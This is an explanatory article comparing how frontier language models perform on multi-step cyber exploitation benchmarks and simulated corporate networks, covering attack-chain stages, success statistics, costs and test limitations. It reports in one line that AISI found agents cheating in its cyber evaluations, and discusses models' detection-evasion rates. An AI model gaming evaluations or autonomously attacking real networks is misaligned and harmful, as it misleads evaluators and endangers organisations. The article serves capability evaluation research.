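# How Capable Language Models Differ in Multi-Step Cyber Exploitation over Long Sessions

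## What a long exploitation session is and how it is scored

In computer security, exploitation means using a flaw in software to make a system do something it should not allow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt this on their own once someone connects them to a computer where they can run commands. In a long exploitation session, a model works for an hour or much longer, often running hundreds of commands, against a target that researchers set up for the test. AI companies, universities and government institutes run these sessions to learn what a model could do for attackers and defenders.

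Comparing models means determining how far each one gets, whether it works through small, precise actions or fast, broad trial and error, and how well it keeps track of its findings as the session grows. A score measures only how far a model gets. Someone has to read the session record to assess the other two.

### From flaw to exploit to attack chain

Suppose a company has a public website, an internal file server and a payroll database. A tester who notices that a certain input crashes the website has found a flaw, or vulnerability, but the crash doesn't give the tester access. If the tester then works out an input that makes the website's machine run commands of their choosing, they have an exploit. To reach the payroll database, they must still look around from that machine, find a password that opens the file server, and find something on the file server that leads to the database. A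 sequence like this, in which each step depends on access or information gained in earlier ones, is called an attack chain.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" in *ExploitGym*, a large set of exploitation tasks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the progress from vulnerability to attack into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. To reach the lowest tier, the agent only has to get its input to the faulty code. The higher tiers, in ascending order, are triggering the flaw, gaining limited control over the program's memory, extending that control outside the program's sandbox, and running the agent's own code.

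Current models climb the lower rungs far more often than the upper ones. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave models two compiled versions of a real program, one from before a security fix and one from after it, and left them to work out what the fix had repaired. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 recovered the flaw in 88% of the 100 tasks and exploited it in 20%. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, came close on recovery with 85% but exploited only 6%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 64% to none. A test that stopped at the crash would have shown the first two models almost level. (The researchers ran their main experiments with the models' safeguards switched off, so the figures describe what the models can do, and an ordinary customer may meet refusals.)

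An attack chain requires still more. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of a realistic intrusion: discover the services that a network exposes, gain a foothold on one machine, collect information from the inside, then spread to other machines. Much of this is exploration and record-keeping. A model that writes excellent exploits may still lose track of which password belongs to which machine.

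*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that "long" can refer to: the number of actions a task requires, the number of milestones a tester can check separately, the depth of the dependency chain, the duration of the run, and the amount of earlier history in the model's context. Renaming a hundred unrelated files takes many actions, but almost none of them depend on each other. The steps in an attack chain do, so an early mistake or omission can make all the later steps fail.

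### How an agent works, and what limits it

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, running commands and reading the results until it finishes or something stops it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, set out one version of the loop:

1. The model reads the history of the session: the task, its own earlier responses and the results of its earlier commands.
2. It decides what to do next and writes a response, which normally calls a tool, for example to run a command or write a file.
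3. The test environment carries out the call and returns a result.
4. The result joins the history, and the model starts again from the longer version.

A turn is one pass through the loop, and an action is the command or script that the model issues before it sees a result. A run is a whole session on one task, from start to stop. Sometimes a model responds without calling a tool, perhaps with a message that it has finished or can't make further progress. Under some tests' rules the run ends there, while other tests tell the model to continue.

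The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. OpenAI and Anthropic build scaffolds for their own products, Codex and Claude Code, while academic teams often write a simpler one and run every model in it. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Lee and Brumley run models under both a uniform scaffold and the maker's own software to separate the effects of the two.

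Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at one time, and the token budget is the total number it may read and write during the whole run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) was written mostly by researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The smallest context window among the models in its main experiment held 200,000 tokens, while the budget for one run on a simulated company network was 100 million.

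The gap arises because the model processes the history again at every turn. An agent that carries 100,000 tokens of history through 500 turns processes 50 million tokens in total, nearly all of them repeats. When the history outgrows the context window, the run must end unless the scaffold shortens the input, usually by replacing the earlier part with a summary.

### Three test formats

Capture-the-flag tasks, the oldest of the common formats, are named after a competition among human hackers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* defines them as tasks in which a model must identify and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", which is a string of characters. Evaluators like the format because a computer can grade it by checking whether two strings match, as Ghanem (2025) points out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the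 institute's methods. The drawback is that an agent that fails at the last moment scores the same as one that never got started. Some evaluators therefore award partial credit. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores ten agents on ten such challenges by the share of intermediate checkpoints that each completes.

The format's other weakness is that its targets are small, which partial credit does not fix. Ghanem describes a typical target as a handful of containers (lightweight simulated machines) on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. Nearly all run Linux, and there are few false trails. Models have also become very good at these tasks. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

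Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 tasks drawn from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use them to execute unauthorized code. It proves success by retrieving a flag, and a second AI agent then checks that it used the intended flaw. Evaluators can turn standard defences on or off.

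Other exploit benchmarks give the agent less information, or different information. Lee and Brumley show the agent the official fix for each of 41 flaws in V8 but no triggering input, and they verify every level of their scale with an automatic check. CyberBinGym withholds both the source code and any description of the flaw. The difficulty of producing "a working exploit" can therefore vary considerably between benchmarks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. None of these tasks requires the agent to move through a network.

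A cyber range is a simulated network built for testing attacks. Ghanem lists what AISI wanted from one: several operating systems, firewalls that separate groups of machines, and clues in one part of the network that are relevant to another, so that the agent has to explore, backtrack and reuse what it has learned. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The score is the number of steps completed, so a run that stalls halfway still shows how far the agent got. Liu and colleagues offer an openly available alternative with eight ranges and 156 internal machines.

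Ranges are still easier than real targets. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Some of Liu and colleagues' ranges do include decoy machines and defensive software.

Success on single tasks is a poor predictor of success on a chain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the institute's expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Yet GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview, by the institute's own count, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, but the drop from about 70% to 20% or 30% is harder to attribute to chance.

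### How small failure rates multiply

Part of such a drop may occur because the success rates of individual steps multiply. An agent with success rate *p* per step completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. If it gets any given step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing a 32-step chain is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success drops below a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), rounded up. With *s* at one half, the invented example looks like this:

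| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps at which the chance falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

Raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the rate of completing the whole chain, although the improvement would look modest on a test of single steps.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that the outcome of one step does not affect the next, and that a single failure ends the attempt, but real agents do retry. If the agent in the example notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of completing the chain rises from 19% to about 92%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an agent notices a failure and whether the target still allows another attempt.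 ExploitGym, for example, lets an agent reset a target to a clean state.

The independence assumption can also err in the other direction, because earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models managed the first step, but accuracy per turn fell over later turns. It fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this sensitivity to past mistakes. Most current agents use such models, so the finding may apply to them only weakly.

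Peng and colleagues propose testing an agent on each stage separately, multiplying the success rates, and using the product as a baseline for the same agent's performance on the whole task. Four stages at 80% each predict about 41%. If the agent finishes only 10% of the time, multiplication alone does not explain the shortfall, and the accumulated history or the agent's own earlier actions may be making later work harder. They cite an example from software repair, where agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. An intruder's earlier actions also affect its later work, though there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size.

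### The units of comparison

Evaluators limit runs in different units. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, Wijayadi and colleagues a nominal 1,000 calls to the model, Wang and colleagues two hours, and the institute's range 100 million tokens. Evaluators can also limit spending, but they more often report the cost of a run than cap it.

Lee and Brumley argue that a limit in turns is the fairest choice, because a limit in dollars penalizes models with a high price per token and a limit in hours penalizes models whose provider is slow that day. Their claim that a turn is the same unit of effort for every model goes too far. As Peng and colleagues observe of software tasks, one command may alter hundreds of files, while the search for a single fault can take many turns. Tokens capture some of this difference, but token use also varies widely. On the ten challenges in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*,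 average use ranged from 8.8 million tokens per run for one model to 58.1 million for another, and heavier use did not reliably go with better results.

Some studies measure sessions in several units. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 averaged about 375 model calls, 70 minutes and an estimated $35 per task, including failures.

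## Simulated company networks: how far each model gets

Public results exist for three of the British institute's cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates an ordinary company network, Cooling Tower an industrial site, and Zero Energy a security-conscious company. In April 2026 the best model finished The Last Ones in three out of ten runs. By December two models were finishing Zero Energy, which is much harder, in every run that wasn't interrupted by technical problems.

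### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. The agent starts with a connection to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in from the internet. AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a run that uses the full 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

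Cooling Tower has seven steps. Its target is an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and valves, which security specialists call operational technology to distinguish it from office IT. An agent also has to get through the range's IT sections. Cooling Tower went unsolved for longer than the 32-step range. The number of steps depends on how finely the designers divided the route, so it is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

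AISI published its results for The Last Ones between April and July 2026. A dash means the text of AISI's posts gives no figure.

| Model | Published | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, second figure | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
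| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | highest, close to 32 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | second, close to 32 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – |

GPT-5.5's average comes from a chart reproduced by the technology site The Decoder. The positions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 come from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which describes the July chart. These two positions need careful interpretation because AISI notes that the chart's lines show averages over ten runs, except where a label marks a best attempt.

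Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps, compared with the 16 that AISI gives for Opus 4.6, but most of the difference comes from its three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. The seven incomplete runs account for the other 124 or so, an average of just under 18 each, which is only a little more than the Opus 4.6 average.

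Based on the same numbers, the steps seem to vary widely in difficulty. If every step had the same chance of success, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96.3% of the time to finish all 32 in 30% of runs, and its failed runs would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged about 18. It most likely completed the early steps with little trouble and failed at a few harder ones later, but with ten runs this is only a guess.

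Mythos Preview improved from 3 to 6 completed runs because, between the two tests, the institute received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a later checkpoint can noticeably change the institute's estimates even when the developer has released no new model. Two studies that both name Mythos Preview may therefore have tested different checkpoints.

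AISI does not explain why GPT-5.5's result changed from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10. Either a second set of runs or a recount of the first would explain it. The distinction matters little, because if the figures come from two separate sets of ten runs, two and three is the most even split possible for five successes.

The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI describes as a first for any model. At that point GPT-5.5, which had done about as well as the first Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, had not solved Cooling Tower.

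### A fast start and an early stall

Two of the models in the July results are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them independently. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro from its competitor DeepSeek. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cyber security when it came out.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model on the chart, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, which both got almost to the end. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier.

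Speed on the early steps therefore did not predict how far a model got. The chain opens with reconnaissance, which a model can evidently do efficiently without the abilities that later steps require. An evaluator who stopped every run at step 7 would have ranked GLM-5.2 first. Its lead was marginal, however, so the result is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 starts faster than the others, but much better evidence that early speed is a poor guide to final progress.

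DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, finishing below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models for cyber tasks even when it was new.

The open-weight models came closer to the closed ones on short, single tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, where the lower figure comes from the single tasks and the higher one from the ranges. It gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them, though its other ranges produced broadly similar results.

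The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. AISI ran the two open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

Whether those 71 runs are useful depends on why the model stops. If it had a 5% chance of finishing in any one run, the chance that at least one of 71 independent runs finished would be about 97%. If it always stopped at the same step because it lacked a skill, more runs would not help. Readers can't tell from the average number of steps which case applies, but the difference matters greatly to attackers and defenders.

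AISI did not adapt its set-up to the open-weight models and believes that it slightly underestimated them. At the time of this comparison, it had not yet been able to test Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. A later assessment of K3 by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covered only a selection of cyber evaluations because of the way K3 was hosted. AISI reported that, overall, K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

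### How little ten runs settle

Ten runs per model leave a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it: it takes an observed success rate and gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, the two limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Setting *z* to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the expression becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%. The interval is 31% to 83% for 6 successes in 10 runs and 6% to 51% for 2 in 10.

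The first version of Mythos Preview could therefore have a success rate on The Last Ones anywhere from one in nine to more than half. The apparent improvement, a doubling from three successes to six, is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, a split of six to three or more uneven would occur about 37% of the time.

Cooling Tower adds some support for a real improvement, since only the later version of Mythos Preview finished it, and two ranges that point the same way are stronger evidence than one. Some larger differences are convincing on one range alone. The later version's 6 of 10 against Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 would arise by chance only about once in 90 times. But ten runs are too few to rank GPT-5.5 against even the later version of Mythos Preview.

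More runs would help. An evaluator needs about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between a 30% and a 60% completion rate. At the Opus price, that is about $3,600 per model, which is small compared with the cost of designing a range. Computing time and staff to read the records may limit the number of runs more than price does.

With a small sample, the average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs. But AISI's charts show the spread only as the range between the best and worst runs, which isn't enough to calculate a confidence interval. The April chart also has the least data on long sessions. AISI had 15 runs each for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only five per model continued to 100 million.

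All these calculations treat the runs as independent attempts by the same model on the same network. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would measure a model's success rate there very precisely, but they wouldn't show how it would do on another company's network.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It then built harder ones, of which Zero Energy is the hardest so far. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in a network where nobody has planted one. AISI built the range with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review its security design.

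The fullest press account, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate divisions for corporate offices, systems management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Staff sign in through a single service, and administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines.

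The agent starts on a Linux machine connected to this network, without an account on any of the company's systems. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division. As proof, it must recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the division's main administrator account. AISI told the agent only this objective. It also kept the range disconnected from the internet, so the agent could not look anything up or download tools.

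AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval | Median time | Median tokens | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | 73.1 million | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | – | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate to 92% and change little else.

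GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run completed the range in 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines cited the five-hour figure, but the model's median run took almost three times as long. GPT-6 Astra's median was almost three times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. One model's runs on the same network can therefore differ in length as much as the typical runs of two successive models, so comparing models by their fastest times would be nearly worthless.

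The small sample is enough to establish a difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra here. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures among the fifteen runs would be Sol's is one in 455. The result doesn't show how close Sol came, because a network without a planned route has no list of steps by which to measure its progress.

An easier test had shown almost no gap between the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's evaluation from September 2026, gives average success rates on individual network attack challenges of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody could have predicted from those rates that one model would succeed in every completed run on the simulated networks and the other in none, because Irregular's challenges were too easy to show most of the difference.

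The range also surprised AISI, which had spent five months designing it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute saying the range "was solved the first time we used it".

How the Astra models worked may matter as much as their score. In passages of the technical report quoted by Help Net Security, AISI describes agents that designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built tools or repaired broken ones. The work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

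An agent that works like this runs careful experiments rather than trying everything in quick succession. It also has to retain a finding from one machine until it becomes useful on another, over a session that may last two days. AISI's account is some of the best evidence so far that a model can do both on a hard target. But it includes no counts, so it does not establish how much of each run was careful experimentation and how much was ordinary trial and error.

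The range itself may also have prompted the behaviour. The designers of The Last Ones had left a route, so a capable agent had less need for original research there than on Zero Energy, where an agent that did none would probably have made no progress. An earlier model might have shown a cruder version of the same behaviour under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the newer models have something it lacks, but a failed run alone is not enough to identify what.

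### The limits of the Zero Energy result

The most important flaw is that a misconfigured router in the range let agents reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards. The agents still had no passwords, but in effect they began inside the network, as agents do on The Last Ones.

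The result therefore shows that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from within, but not that they can enter one from outside. The mistake probably does not explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, since all three faced the same range. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should let it measure each ability separately.

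AISI had to turn off one family of Windows protections on the network because it did not work well on simulated machines. The family includes a feature that guards stored credentials, and its absence matters more here than on most ranges because the agent's goal was to obtain a stored credential. The systems also had only the security updates available before September 2026.

The simulated networks also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms or disconnect machines, though protective software ran automatically. The median GPT-6 Astra run lasted 42.6 hours, so a competent team would have had nearly two days to notice it. Irregular's September figures put GPT-6 Astra's success rate in evasion challenges at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 51%, so the ability to avoid detection had not meaningfully improved between the two models, at least on those tasks.

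Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" may mean different things in the two tests. A network with some protections turned off, no defenders and an unintended way in is easier to attack than the term "hardened" implies.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not describe the public versions. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve the results. That is a fair description of what the models can do in a laboratory, but it applies less clearly to real companies, because the test had no defenders and a misplaced starting point.

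The simulated network also doesn't closely resemble a typical company's. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organizations now use cloud services to manage their accounts. It has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a working business. Some of these differences make real networks easier to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

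Haigh's overall judgement seems about right on this evidence. He warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. For this second claim to hold, some real networks need only be weaker than Zero Energy and poorly monitored.

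He also expected open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027, reasoning that they trail the leading models by four to six months. This prediction is less well supported. When AISI measured the lag, it warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On the ranges, the lag was also closer to seven months than to four.

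Every model that AISI tested on Zero Energy came from OpenAI, so the result compares three successive products of one company and doesn't show how Anthropic's or Google's models would do. AISI has said it will test other companies' models, but that depends on access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the institute might not receive new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra after that report, so OpenAI, at least, cannot have withheld every new model.

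### Why an agent stalls

A range shows where an agent stopped but not why. AISI distinguishes two explanations for a stall. The agent may lack the technical skill for a particular step, so it identifies what to do but cannot do it. Or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. In that case it could complete the step if given the step directly, but it has lost a password it found hours earlier or gone back to searching machines it has already searched.

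The two are hard to tell apart in GLM-5.2's results. GLM-5.2 was as good as Opus 4.6 on single tasks. AISI also compared the models on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same older models, so a low token limit does not explain its match on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then fell behind. One would expect a model that has trouble sustaining a plan to do as well on single tasks but not get as far on a chain.

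However, a success rate across 70 or 96 tasks is an average over many skills, so two models with the same average can be weak at different skills. If the twelfth step of The Last Ones requires something that GLM-5.2 does badly, the model will stop there however well it plans. With so few ranges to compare, failure at a single step can be mistaken for a general weakness.

An agent that finishes a run may also have reached the goal without using the skills the designers wanted to test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores on The Last Ones were still rising at 100 million tokens, so some runs that seem to have stalled may have just ended too early.

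Evaluators could distinguish between the explanations for GLM-5.2 by starting the model at step 12 with an empty history and a short, accurate list of everything a successful run would have found by then. If it got past the step, it already had the skill and the long session was the problem. If it failed over repeated attempts, the step itself would be the likelier explanation. This experiment is close to the stage-by-stage baseline that Peng and colleagues propose for long tasks. It would suit The Last Ones, which has 32 marked steps, but not Zero Energy, whose designers did not specify where step 12 would be.

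## Benchmarks that ask for a working exploit

Exploit benchmarks test only one hard step of an attack, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Simpler tests stop once a model has reproduced the flaw, but the largest differences between models appear after that point.

### How ExploitBench scores a run

ExploitBench uses real versions of V8 with their normal defences switched on. One defence is the V8 sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. An attacker who corrupts that memory still has to get past the sandbox to control the rest of the program. According to Lee and Brumley, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit of this kind for any of the 41 flaws.

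Each of nine models was run three times on every flaw. The agent has no internet access and can submit any number of programs for grading within its 300 turns. Once it demonstrates a capability, that capability counts for the rest of the run, even if a later submission fails to reproduce it. The agent can therefore develop the parts of an exploit separately before joining them.

The grader tests the agent's program instead of relying on the agent's claims. To see whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the grader places a random number there and checks whether the agent's program returns it. It runs the check three times, with a different memory layout each time, and all three must succeed. More than 400 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, but none earned credit by using them.

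The main results come from a uniform scaffold that gives the model no help during the run. A second set of runs adds reminders to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate progress when three quarters of the turns are gone, and to continue if the model stops early. The scaffold sends these reminders without human involvement, and they contain no advice about the flaw, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes them as human hints. Lee and Brumley added runs in OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5 only.

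Anthropic ran the Claude models on its own infrastructure because Lee and Brumley had no access to Mythos Preview. They then audited and reproduced the results Anthropic sent them.

### Where the models stop

The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier in the uniform scaffold without reminders. It counts the best of the three runs.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Limited memory control | Control beyond the sandbox | Top tier |
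|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that ended when the model triggered the flaw would put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, but two tiers higher the lead is 21 to 2. A test that counted only complete exploits would hide the differences among all the models except Mythos Preview, because each of them would score zero. That includes GPT-5.5, whose one entry in the top tier stopped short of a complete exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control over memory on 16 flaws and Kimi K2.6 on none, a difference that appears only in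 the middle of the scale.

The top tier has two capabilities: redirecting the program's execution and running code of the agent's choosing. GPT-5.5 achieved only the first in these runs, but it achieved the second on the same flaw when it ran in Codex.

The models differ mainly in whether they get past the sandbox. Several public models reach it but few go further, so Kang and colleagues reported the share of runs that got past it in their own measurements with ExploitBench. Most models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Only six of Mythos Preview's 18 successes involved these flaws, so its lead does not depend on one favourable category.

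Lee and Brumley argue that the public models fail because of limits in their reasoning and that more turns wouldn't help much. Their best evidence is that failed runs ended at widely varying points, many with turns left. Their averages don't support their claim that each step up the scale takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. Mythos Preview needed 63 turns on average to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain limited memory control and 206 to get beyond the sandbox.

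Mythos Preview itself might have had more than 18 successes with a larger turn budget. It got past the sandbox after 206 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so some runs had few turns left to finish the exploit.

### Two sets of runs behind one headline

In May 2026, press reports commonly credited Mythos Preview with two figures that don't describe the same runs: an average score of 9.90 out of 16 and the top tier on 21 flaws. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the score is the number of capabilities a model demonstrated, averaged over all its runs. With reminders, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and reached the top tier on 16 flaws. Without reminders, it averaged 9.55 and reached the top tier on 18.

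*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, acknowledges that the figure of 21 comes from combining the sets from runs with and without reminders. Thirteen flaws appear in both sets. Three appear only in the set with reminders and five only in the set without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The reminders seem to have had little effect on how often Mythos Preview finished an exploit.

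Reminders mattered more for other models. With them, GPT-5.5 gained limited memory control on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Part of Gemini's decline came from connection errors, which ended more of its runs early. Reminders can therefore change which of two models scores higher, so a fair comparison needs to use the same setting for both.

GPT-5.5 did best in Codex with reminders, where it averaged 5.51 and reached the top tier on two flaws. In the same runs it got past the sandbox on 10 of the 41 flaws, including those two. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, puts the share of flaws where it got past the sandbox at about half, but the published results give 24%, even when all of GPT-5.5's configurations are combined.

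These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and other models from later in 2026, so they are a better guide to the gaps between tiers than to the current ranking. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported score of 0.780 for Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. If that is the average as a fraction of 16, it equals about 12.5 points, but the site lists no verified result, so the figure is too weak to support a comparison. The CyberBinGym results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are better evidence that the pattern continues in newer models.

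### What a working exploit costs

Mythos Preview's runs with reminders cost $36,428 in total, almost twelve times the $3,075 for GPT-5.5 in Codex with reminders. Both models had three attempts at each of 41 flaws, which makes 123 runs each, and only one of Mythos Preview's is missing. The difference therefore comes from the average cost of a run, which was $299 for Mythos Preview and $25 for GPT-5.5.

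Dividing each total by the number of flaws brought to the top tier gives a very different comparison. The totals and counts below come from a copy of Lee and Brumley's leaderboard.

| Model and set-up | Average score, of 16 | Flaws at top tier | Total cost | Cost per top-tier flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, uniform scaffold | 9.55 | 18 | $25,083 | $1,394 |
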